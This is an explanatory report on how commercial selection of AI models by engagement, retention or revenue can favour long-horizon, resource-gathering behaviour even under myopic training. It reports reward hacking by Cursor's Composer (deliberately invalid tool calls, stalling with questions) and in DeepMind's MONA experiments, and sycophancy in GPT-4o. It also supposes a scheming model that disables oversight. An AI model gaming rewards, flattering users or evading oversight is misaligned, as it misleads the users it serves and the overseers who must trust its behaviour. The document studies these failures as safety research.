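# Retraining on commercially successful deployments: how selection can give myopically trained models long-horizon, resource-favouring behaviour

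## Myopic training and the selection that surrounds it

Retraining on commercially successful deployments means building new AI models from earlier ones that did well with users or customers. It combines two optimization processes. Training adjusts a model's parameters according to its performance on single tasks. Selection compares whole models, or collections of their outputs, by revenue, usage or task success, and determines which are used to build the next model. Because selection works over weeks or months, it can reward effects that appear long after a task has ended. It could therefore favour models that accumulate users, data, permissions or money, even if training never rewards anything beyond the current task. There is little direct evidence that this happens in commercial models, and the case for it rests mostly on small experiments and argument.

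A large AI model is a neural network, made of simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, then fine-tune it by training it further on narrower material. One common form of fine-tuning is reinforcement learning, in which the developer gives the model's outputs a score, called the reward. After a batch of attempts, an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. This adjustment is called a gradient update, and a saved copy of the weights at any point is a checkpoint. After release, developers collect user feedback, track performance and often fine-tune the model again. Abilities accumulate over successive rounds because each round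 builds on the existing model instead of starting from scratch.

An episode is the stretch of activity that a developer treats as one unit for reward, such as a game of chess, a conversation or a coding task. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines it more exactly as the set of actions that share reward with the current one. An episode need not match a single transcript. If a developer trains a model to check its own work and rewards the checking separately, the work and the check are two episodes. Many conversations form a single episode if their results together determine one reward.

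### Why a developer might want a myopic model

Training is myopic when each update depends only on results within the current episode. The usual way to express how far ahead an update reaches is the return, the quantity by which reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens an action:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. A developer can apply this cut-off to every action, or can count later rewards within a conversation and ignore any that come after it ends. Training is myopic in both cases, with a horizon of one action or one conversation.

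The main reason to want such a cut-off is reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Some hacks take several steps, with an early action setting up a later payoff, and these are hard for a human overseer to spot. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied this problem at Google DeepMind with a model that first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being valid and correct, but not for being thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, and its code did badly on better, held-out tests. When the researchers kept the same rewards but let each step's update depend only on that step's reward, the model earned less reward but wrote better code.

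The cut-off prevents a model from discovering surprising long plans that happen to be excellent, such as the move with which the Go program AlphaGo baffled experts in its match against Lee Sedol. To recover some foresight, Farquhar and colleagues add a reward for how useful an overseer expects an action to be later on. They insist that this approval must not depend on what actually happens, and another of their experiments shows why. A model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, and the decision to lend or refuse was based on the rewritten text. When the researchers scored each rewrite by letting a frozen model make the decision and checking the result, the rewriting model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. The updates were still myopic, but the hacking returned because the scores depended on real outcomes.

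That result applies to commercial selection only by analogy, because it involved no market. But renewals and revenue are also real outcomes, and a developer who uses them to choose models reintroduces such outcomes at a different point in the process.

### The intuitive and the incentivized episode

*Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on whether models might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power, distinguishes two kinds of episode, which can differ in length. The intuitive episode is the natural-looking unit at whose end the developer gives reward. The incentivized episode is the span of time after an action over which training actively pressures the model to care about consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can be at most six months long, because no update could have reflected anything later, and it may be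 far shorter. The two often coincide, since developers tend to reset the environment between episodes, but someone has to check whether they do in a given case.

His illustration is an agent that chooses once a day between taking 1 unit of reward for itself and giving 10 units to the next day's agent. The developer calls each day an episode. Taking always earns exactly 1 unit more that day than giving (11 against 10 if yesterday's agent gave, 1 against 0 otherwise), so an update that uses only today's reward pushes towards taking. If tomorrow's reward counts with weight γ, giving loses 1 unit and gains 10γ, so it yields more than taking once γ exceeds 0.1. Over 90 days, an agent that always takes collects 90 units, while one that always gives collects nothing on the first day and 10 on each of the others, or 890 in all.

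Whether training produces a taker or a giver depends on details of the algorithm. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) ran a similar game with γ set to 0. Simple policy-gradient agents, which adjust their behaviour directly towards whatever earned reward, learned to take. Carlsmith's explanation is that an update made on a lucky day strengthens the better action on that day but does not strengthen the earlier choice that made the day lucky. He was not certain of this, because if the agent cannot tell which kind of day it is in, and more surprising rewards cause larger updates, a day that begins with a gift might also strengthen the habit of giving, at least at first.

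Q-learning keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. In three of five runs reported by Krueger and colleagues, a Q-learning agent kept giving about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, even though the algorithm ignored future reward. An agent that gave yesterday will probably give today, so most of its experience of giving comes from days when it also benefited from the previous day's gift. As a result, it overestimates the value of giving. Setting the discount factor γ to 0 therefore does not by itself establish that the incentivized episode is one day long.

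Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present when some behaviour would raise performance, and hidden when the learner nevertheless behaves as if the incentive were absent. In the daily game, the incentive to give is always present. Policy-gradient training hides it, but Q-learning sometimes reveals it, and so can population-based training, which replaces the worst agents with copies of the best.

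A commenter beneath Carlsmith's text objected that the incentivized episode is a confused concept and that some of his conclusions about beyond-episode goals are therefore invalid. Carlsmith defines the episode as a span of time beyond which training does not directly pressure the model to care. The commenter argued that no span shorter than the whole of training fits this definition, because knowing which events provide the incentives does not tell us what they incentivize. For example, a developer could use ten-minute episodes and reward every sign that the model cares about next year. All the feedback would arrive within the episode, but it would still pressure the model to care about what happens afterwards. The commenter also rejected calling this pressure indirect, since pressure to keep a number small is equally pressure to keep its square small. The commenter allowed that the objection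 might make only a modest practical difference, changing "this cannot happen" to "this is rare".

The objection succeeds against any argument that rules out beyond-episode goals by definition alone. Carlsmith had already partly conceded the point. He discusses a company that rewards a model now for actions that seem likely to raise long-term profit, grants that this can produce a model that really pursues long-term profit, and admits that his definition gets tricky there. The dispute does not address the causal question of how long after an action its actual results can still change the weights. That question is the one that matters for commercial selection, and the answer depends on more than gradient updates.

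### Inner and outer loops

Krueger and colleagues take the terms inner loop and outer loop from meta-learning, the use of machine learning to improve learning algorithms. The inner loop is the ordinary training that adjusts one model's weights. The outer loop uses the results of that training to select which models or settings to carry forward. In a company, this selection may be partly automated and partly made by people in meetings.

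In an invented example, a firm sells a customer-support chatbot and trains it on single conversations, with a reward at the end of each for a solved problem and a satisfied customer. Nothing that happens after the conversation affects any gradient update. The firm deploys two versions, each to 200 client businesses, and they earn equal rewards per conversation. The only difference is that version B more often suggests that the client connect its order database so that the bot can look things up. At the end of the quarter, 150 of version A's clients and 170 of version B's renew their contracts, perhaps because a connected database makes it inconvenient to leave. The firm drops version A and fine-tunes the next release from version B's checkpoint.

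No weight was updated in response to a renewal, but renewals are the reason the weights in next quarter's product descend from version B's. The selection window, meaning the time between a model's action and the developer's measurement of its success for selection, was up to three months, while the episode lasted perhaps ten minutes. A lineage is a series of models in which each is built from its predecessors' weights, outputs or training recipe. If the firm extends the lineage in this way every quarter, a suggestion made in spring can still influence the model on sale the following winter, and there is no longer a fixed point at which to apply Carlsmith's six-month ceiling. Carlsmith does count outer loops among the ways that training can reward optimization across intuitive episodes, though he thinks they are usually weak compared with gradient descent.

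Deployment data can enter either loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor serves a checkpoint to users, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new checkpoint and deploys it, all in about five hours. The users' reactions feed directly into a gradient update, so they belong to the inner loop, while the decision whether to ship the new checkpoint belongs to the outer loop. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects that delay to grow as its agents take on longer tasks, and is adapting its training for this.

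### Four claims

The thesis that commercial selection can give myopically trained models long-horizon, resource-favouring behaviour combines four claims:

1. The outer loop responds to consequences that appear after the episode has ended.
2. It can favour behaviour that gathers resources, such as users, data, permissions, computing power or money.
3. Successor models inherit that behaviour.
4. No single model needs to plan for any of this.

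The first condition is nearly true by definition wherever a developer chooses models by renewals or revenue, but it is unclear how much those figures affect the choice. The second requires that gathering resources help a model succeed commercially, and it could easily do the opposite. For example, a bot that keeps asking for database access might annoy clients into cancelling. In that case the outer loop would still select over a long horizon, but for tact, speed or low cost. The third depends on what the developer passes on to the next model. Copied weights preserve nearly everything at first, although later training can erase it, while a reused training recipe may preserve very little.

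The thesis differs from the more familiar worry about schemers, which in Carlsmith's sense have goals that reach beyond the episode and perform well in training as a means to them. Version B of the chatbot doesn't need such a goal. It may only tend to mention the database when a customer asks about an order, without representing renewals at all. The daily game shows this more clearly. An agent built to give every day, with no memory and no forecast, beats the taker by 800 units over 90 days, so a developer comparing totals would keep it.

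Alex Mallen's essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* puts both cases in one framework. Mallen argues that we should expect AI systems to contain patterns of computation whose behaviour causes those patterns to be selected. A schemer wants something that follows from being selected, such as long-term power, so it has a reason to get itself selected. Other models may have what Mallen calls a kludge, a collection of narrower drives and habits that happen to score well. He also distinguishes between gathering resources as a cause of selection, as with the chatbot's habit or when it helps a model finish a coding task, and gathering them as something a model hopes to do once selection has given it influence.

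An observer who sees only training behaviour may be unable to tell a model that seeks long-run power from one with a habit of suggesting database connections. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen stresses that models that behave almost identically in training can behave very differently in deployment, depending on what drives them. The power-seeking model might disable oversight when it gets the chance, while the other would probably keep suggesting connections, even to clients whose contracts had already ended. Selection on renewals would favour both equally, so the fourth claim is only that the effect can occur without hidden long-term goals, not that such goals are absent.

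## How commercial results decide which models and data are kept

In the invented chatbot example, renewals determined which version the developer kept. Published accounts from real developers describe other signals, ranging from a keypress within seconds to return visits over a month. These results influence development at three points: when a developer compares checkpoints on live users, when it selects training data from users' interactions, and when it decides which of its models to develop further, replace or withdraw.

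### Comparing checkpoints on live users

Developers usually compare checkpoints with an A/B test, which assigns users at random to one of two versions and measures how the groups behave. Because assignment is random, a difference too large for chance must come from the versions. The developer doesn't need to know which of the winning model's behaviours made the difference, and often doesn't know. Any effect that appears before the measurement ends counts towards the result, even if training never rewarded it.

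Cursor's loops are fast even by the industry's standards. The company first used live feedback for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, each of which can produce a suggestion that the user accepts or rejects. They explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

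0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A model that maximizes this reward makes a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent and otherwise shows nothing. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Cursor takes up to two hours to deploy each checkpoint and gather users' responses.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Users therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Feedback from a commercial product made this model less intrusive because the reward penalised unwanted suggestions.

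Cursor later extended the method to its coding agent, Composer. Each five-hour cycle uses billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Short cycles matter because the data should come from the model that the developer is training. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still improves the objective.

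In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the new version's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to persist in the user's code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses also came 10.3 per cent faster, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages. These measures do not include payments or renewals.

Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the structured requests an agent issues to have other software read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

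In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it faced no penalty for code it didn't write. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never reversed the incentive to ask them instead of editing. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

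Both exploits show how much can depend on the rule that turns users' behaviour into training data, though they were rewarded immediately and so are not examples of long-horizon behaviour. Cursor argues that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in simulations, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving, and that each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. The clarifying questions do not fit this argument well, because Cursor discovered them by monitoring editing rates.

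*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. During reinforcement learning, Meta held the earlier conversation fixed and optimized only the model's final response, so the training horizon was one message. To compare versions, Meta typically gave each one 10 per cent of traffic and measured the breadth and depth of engagement over seven days. Breadth is the share of periods within the week in which a user engages at all, averaged over users. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engage at least once.

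Seven of the eight models that Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024 improved on the existing model in both breadth and depth, with the largest gains being 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. Training did not look past the current message, but Meta chose between models partly by what users did over the following week. This closely matches the arrangement that the thesis concerns. A habit in a model that brought users back on the fifth day could help that model be chosen, even though no training update had measured the fifth day. There is no evidence that such a habit spread. Meta also trained the model to produce responses that human annotators found engaging, and these could bring users back without selection between versions.

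The exception was version 12, which gained 0.05 per cent in breadth and lost 2.9 per cent in depth. Meta trains its chat models against a reward model, a separate network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. On users' messages, the reward model rated version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time, when the usual preference rate is 50 to 65 per cent. On messages from Meta's internal testers, a similar reward model rated version 12 higher only 43.7 per cent of the time. The week-long test had exposed a fault from training, which had taught version 12 to score well with the reward model in ways that did not please people. Its use of emojis had also risen sharply. Meta now aims for a preference rate of about 60 per cent and treats anything above 65 per cent as a warning.

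Meta also uses A/B tests to choose training methods. It trained two models from the same checkpoint and data with different reinforcement learning algorithms, found that one produced 1.52 per cent more breadth, and adopted that algorithm. A choice like this can affect every later version, because the training procedure is passed on.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, did well in live tests, but the company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been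 limiting sycophancy, the model's tendency to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

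Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the A/B test in more detail in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers built many candidate updates, and OpenAI chose the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety to test on some of its users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language.

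OpenAI's own account mentions only "usage patterns" among the things it measures in such tests, so the detail about daily return comes only from four employees. It is consistent with what OpenAI was tracking at the time. In early 2023, the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure. An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporters that the company looks at return visits because they show ChatGPT is useful.

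A visit the next day happens after the conversation in which a user presses a thumbs-up button. If the employees are right, OpenAI selected partly on a consequence that came after any natural episode had ended, and it chose a model that tried to prolong conversations. Selecting on return visits may not have caused the sycophancy, because the reward from users' thumbs ratings had already encouraged it during training, and it is unclear whether the losing candidates were any less flattering. But the A/B test determined which candidate OpenAI released, and that alone would be enough for the outer loop to matter.

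The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. Complaints about absurd flattery began immediately, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions included in every conversation. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback only partly fixed the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG, which was one of the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. Going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. A developer that selects whole models can therefore keep a trait it dislikes because the same model has abilities it wants.

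OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add evaluations for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, improve its A/B tests and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. A shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Lengthening the selection window in this way could remove flattery that users tire of after a week, but it would also let slower effects, such as a user's growing reliance on the model, influence which behaviour survives.

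### Picking training data out of users' interactions

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, was selecting responses by their effect on engagement before most of these systems existed. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled a response as engaging if the user then sent at least a set number of further messages. Such labels need no paid annotators, and the company had 50 million partial conversations to use. The researchers trained a small reward model to predict the labels. In the standard set-up, the chatbot drafted four responses to each message and the reward model picked which one the user saw. This changed what users read but not the chatbot's weights, although the researchers also planned to fine-tune the chatbot on later conversations.

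Chai tested its reward models in two stages. The first stage compared average conversation length in a test lasting about twelve hours. A reward model that beat the previous best then went through a 30-day test with at least 10,000 new users in each group. This second test measured retention, the fraction of new users still using the app after a given number of days. The method lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent and raised retention by more than 30 per cent.

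One 30-day experiment at Chai compared reward models that predicted different user behaviours. Choosing responses likely to keep the conversation going lengthened conversations by 23.6 per cent and raised retention by 12.1 per cent. Choosing responses that users were unlikely to ask the chatbot to regenerate lengthened conversations by only 3.6 per cent but raised retention by 24.7 per cent. A reward model that predicted both behaviours lengthened conversations by 16.8 per cent and raised retention by 30.3 per cent. Chai would therefore have kept the first reward model if it had selected on conversation length, but the combined one if it had selected on a month's retention.

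The length of a test can affect which model wins, even when the measure stays the same. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared chat systems on Chai's platform over 30 days. A blend of three small models, with one chosen at random to write each response, retained users better than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. Vicuna, one of the models in the blend, started with lower retention than the blend but lost its users more slowly. On the researchers' fitted curves, Vicuna would eventually catch up, so a long enough test might have had a different winner.

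Meta builds training sets from a sample of users' messages. A model drafts several responses to each message, and a reward model scores them. The best response joins the training set if its score passes a threshold, and the next version learns to imitate it. The ranking depends partly on predictions of whether the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether the user will give a thumbs-up. Every version starts from the Llama 3.1 70B checkpoint, so each version appears to influence the next largely through this data, the annotators' rankings and the training recipe.

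Nie and colleagues considered these predictions unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so a model optimized for thumbs-ups would learn to flatter. Users also tend to give one after a final answer but not after an early clarifying question, which favours long answers over useful questions. Using the predictions only to rank examples reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it, because imitating selected successes works as a form of reinforcement learning.

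*The Wall Street Journal*, in an article that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reported that ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. People who worked on the model said that heavy use of these choices brought little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. However, the model did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers.

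The company also used internal dashboards to track how much GPT-4o contributed to the number of daily users. Because the model was successful with users, engineers kept using the same signals in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that overuse could make the model unsafe. In December 2025, after GPT-4o's troubles, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". OpenAI said it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence.

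### Continuing, replacing and retiring models

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, which validated users less. Paying customers protested, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours (Techzine, *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*). Some wanted more time to move their work to another model, and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI (2026) states that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more control over warmth and tone.

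On 13 February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, this time citing those improvements and noting that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The 0.1 per cent figure is a poor guide to how many people would have picked GPT-4o if both models had been equally available, because OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default and restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers.

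OpenAI learned which of GPT-4o's traits users missed and tried to build similar ones into later models. None of this required passing on GPT-4o's weights. The later models also faced commercial pressure. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley warned staff that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also released and retired models quickly, and it removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026.

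Cursor also plans to train a model that will not inherit its predecessors' weights. It built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same open-source checkpoint, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It is now working with SpaceXAI to train a much larger successor from scratch, using ten times the total compute and both companies' data and training techniques. If Composer's users have encouraged some habit, it can pass to the new model only through that data or those techniques.

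Developers also choose between whole product lines. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion while OpenAI's was about $40 billion, and that OpenAI responded to Anthropic's lead by winding down side projects such as the video app Sora. Revenue is a likely motive for such a decision, but it is not a rule for selecting one model over another.

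### Where revenue itself is the measure

The clearest documented uses of sales as a measure come from narrow systems. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a model that ranks potential customers for sales staff and is trained by reinforcement learning on the results of their work. In a 160-day A/B test across two provincial markets, it increased successful sales by 4.7 per cent in one and 8.7 per cent in the other, though the smaller gain was barely statistically significant. Each salesperson converted between 1.6 and 2.7 more customers over the period. The product was an expensive durable good, so the measured outcome was close to revenue.

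The Chinese shopping platform Taobao tested a model that suggests search queries on its homepage. Over 30 days, according to *AIGQ* (2026), the model increased the number of orders credited to its suggestions by 10.31 per cent and their total value by 10.68 per cent. The proportion of users who returned within a week rose by 3.73 per cent. Taobao updates the model daily with a reward based on clicks, which follow a suggestion almost at once, while the test counted orders and return visits over a much longer period. A company that used such a test to decide which model to keep would be selecting a model trained on short-term rewards for its longer-term sales, though the sales measurements alone do not prove that Taobao made its choice this way.

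The software company Intercom comes close to tying its income to a language model's performance. Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, reports that Intercom charges for outcomes achieved by its customer-support agent, Fin, and quotes the company as saying that this has focused all its staff on resolving more customer conversations. Intercom announced its own model for the agent in *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026), and VentureBeat reported that the existing outcome-based pricing would apply to it. On Fin's product page, Intercom advertises the successor, Apex 2.0, as producing 8.6 per cent more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0. If Intercom chooses its models by resolutions, it is nearly choosing them by revenue. However, its pricing and advertising do not establish that it uses resolutions as a training reward or to decide which checkpoint to release.

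It is an inference that developers select general-purpose assistants directly on revenue. OpenAI, Meta and Cursor describe choosing models and data by preferences, engagement and what happens to the model's edits. These signals probably matter to them partly because satisfied and returning users bring in money, but the companies do not describe choosing a checkpoint because it earned more. Evidence from narrow systems also needs careful interpretation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that few cases meet its standard for documented commercial use, because many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on historical data. Companies that do use reinforcement learning in production usually confine it to one component of a larger system.

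Arranged by selection window, the loops run from seconds to almost two years:

| Selection window | Loop | What the developer measures | What passes on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Training of Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Updated weights | Jackson and colleagues |
| 10 minutes | Meta's choice of training examples | Whether users are likely to reply, alongside other scores | Responses for the next version to imitate | Nie and colleagues |
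| About 1 hour | Training of Cursor's Composer | Users' reactions to edits | Updated weights, as often as every five hours | Jackson and colleagues |
| About 12 hours | Chai's first test of reward models | Conversation length | The reward model that picks responses | Irvine and colleagues |
| Up to a day | Taobao's daily updates | Clicks | Updated weights | *AIGQ* |
| At least a day | OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o updates | Preferences and daily return | The winning candidate | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
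| 7 days | Meta's comparison of versions | Breadth and depth of engagement | A model version or training method | Nie and colleagues |
| 30 days | Chai's retention tests | Return visits | A reward model or chat system | Irvine and colleagues; Lu and colleagues |
| 30 days | Taobao's A/B test | Orders, sales value and return visits | The query model, if sales decide its release | *AIGQ* |
| Up to 160 days | Ranking of sales leads | Completed sales | A ranking model trained on sales results | *SalesLoop* |
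| Up to 21 months | Restoration and retirement of GPT-4o, launched in May 2024 | Customers' requests and share of daily use | Conversational style, rebuilt in later models | OpenAI |

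## Fine-tuning on outputs that succeeded

A developer can optimize a model for commercial success without calculating a reward. The developer lets the model serve customers, discards the transcripts that fail some test of success, and trains the next model to imitate the rest. This is filtered fine-tuning, and Meta does a version of it when it trains on its models' highest-scoring responses. The training step is ordinary next-token prediction, which adjusts the model's weights to make each token of a transcript more likely given the text before it. That step contains no information about customers or revenue, so any pressure towards success has to come from the choice of transcripts.

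### Why imitating successes optimizes for success

Suppose a support chatbot answers a common question in two ways, each half of the time. Answer A solves the customer's problem in 60 per cent of cases and answer B in 40 per cent. In 1,000 conversations, A succeeds 300 times and B 200 times. If the firm trains the model on those 500 successes and it imitates them perfectly, it will give answer A 60 per cent of the time. Repeating the process with the new model's transcripts raises the figure to 69 per cent, and a third round raises it to 77 per cent.

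The general form follows from Bayes' rule. For any output y,

new share of y = old share of y × P(success | y) / P(success)

An output's share grows if it succeeds more often than average and shrinks if it succeeds less often. The formula includes only the chance of success, not how the output brings success about or how long that takes.

Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, proved that this kind of imitation is a special case of REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. REINFORCE samples N outputs, gives each a reward R, and moves the weights in the direction

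(1/N) Σ Rᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where π(y | x) is the model's probability of producing output y in response to prompt x, and ∇log π(y | x) is the change in the weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. Now let R be 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one. The invalid outputs contribute nothing to the sum. If N₊ outputs are valid, what remains is

(N₊/N) × [the average of ∇log π(yᵢ | xᵢ) over the valid outputs]

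The part in square brackets is the direction in which fine-tuning on the valid outputs moves the weights. The two methods therefore move the model in the same direction, and their step sizes differ only by a factor equal to the success rate. This means that a developer who fine-tunes on valid outputs is training on a yes-or-no reward, even without writing one down.

Strictly, this holds only for a step taken from the model that produced the outputs. Developers often reuse older transcripts too, and Corrêa and colleagues extended the proof to cover them. If a fraction w of the valid data comes from an earlier model, each valid output has an effective reward proportional to

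(1 − w) + w × π_old(y | x) / π(y | x)

(An exact version would also adjust the ratio for the two models' different success rates.) If w is one half, a success that the old model was ten times as likely to produce as the current one gets 5.5 times the weight of a success that both were equally likely to produce. Old transcripts can therefore bring back a habit that the current model has almost lost.

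Users, rather than the developer, may do the filtering. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on web text that included outputs of GPT-3, and people are more likely to post outputs that did what they wanted. Corrêa and colleagues warn that users' choices then act as a reward function that the developer cannot inspect or control, and that could work against the model's safety training.

Imitating successes is a cautious way to optimize. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that training a model away from its failures can damage it, because the algorithm can keep lowering the probability of a bad output without limit. Dropping the failures removes that danger, but it also keeps the model close to the data it imitates, which limits how far it can improve before the developer has to collect new outputs. One round of filtering therefore usually has a mild effect,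 though a developer who collects new transcripts with every release can run many rounds.

### How a small advantage compounds

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens over repeated rounds of training on selected outputs. They had image generators in mind. Midjourney offers four images for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged images, and later models can train on them.

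In their model, each output x has a reward r(x) that measures its appeal. A user sees K outputs and picks one at random, with chances proportional to e^r, so an output whose reward is higher by 0.5 is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely to win as its rival. The next model learns to reproduce the winners perfectly. When K is very large, the share of each output changes from round t to round t + 1 according to

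pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · e^r(x) / (average of e^r under pₜ)

This has the same form as the chatbot calculation, with e^r in place of the chance of success. A reward advantage of 0.5 corresponds to success rates of, say, 33 per cent versus 20 per cent.

Take a behaviour that appears in 1 per cent of outputs and has a reward advantage of 0.5 over everything else. Its odds start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 1.65 each round. After ten rounds they have grown by a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148, to about 148 to 99, which is a share of 60 per cent. Smaller choice sets slow this down considerably, because a winner chosen from K candidates can multiply its share by at most K in one round. Applying Ferbach and colleagues' formula for finite K to the same behaviour gives these shares:

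| Rounds | Users pick from 2 | Users pick from 4 | Users pick from very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 2.9% | 5.5% | 11% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 26% | 60% |

The speed also depends on how much outputs differ in reward. Ferbach and colleagues proved that each round raises the average of e^r by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r) / e^r*

where Var is the variance and r* is the highest reward the original model can reach. If all outputs were equally appealing, picking winners would change nothing. In the example, the variance is small while the behaviour is rare, largest when it appears in half of the outputs, and small again once it has taken over. A developer who checked after three rounds would find it in at most 4 per cent of outputs and might dismiss it. If the loop runs indefinitely on nothing but its own winners, the variance falls to zero and only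 outputs with the highest reward survive.

The paper also links this selection rule to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training models on people's preferences. That method maximizes average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the original (a measure of how much their probability distributions differ). The best solution is proportional to p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β), where p₀ is the original model and r is the reward. Applying the selection rule t times gives p₀(x) · e^(t·r(x)), so the two are identical when β = 1/t.

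Ten rounds of fine-tuning on the winning outputs are thus equivalent to one round of preference training with a penalty of 0.1, and a hundred rounds to a penalty of 0.01. A developer who refuses to train with so weak a penalty might still get the same result through a series of modest updates. The equivalence assumes very many candidates, perfect imitation and a constant reward. In practice, the reward shifts as customers' preferences and developers' metrics change.

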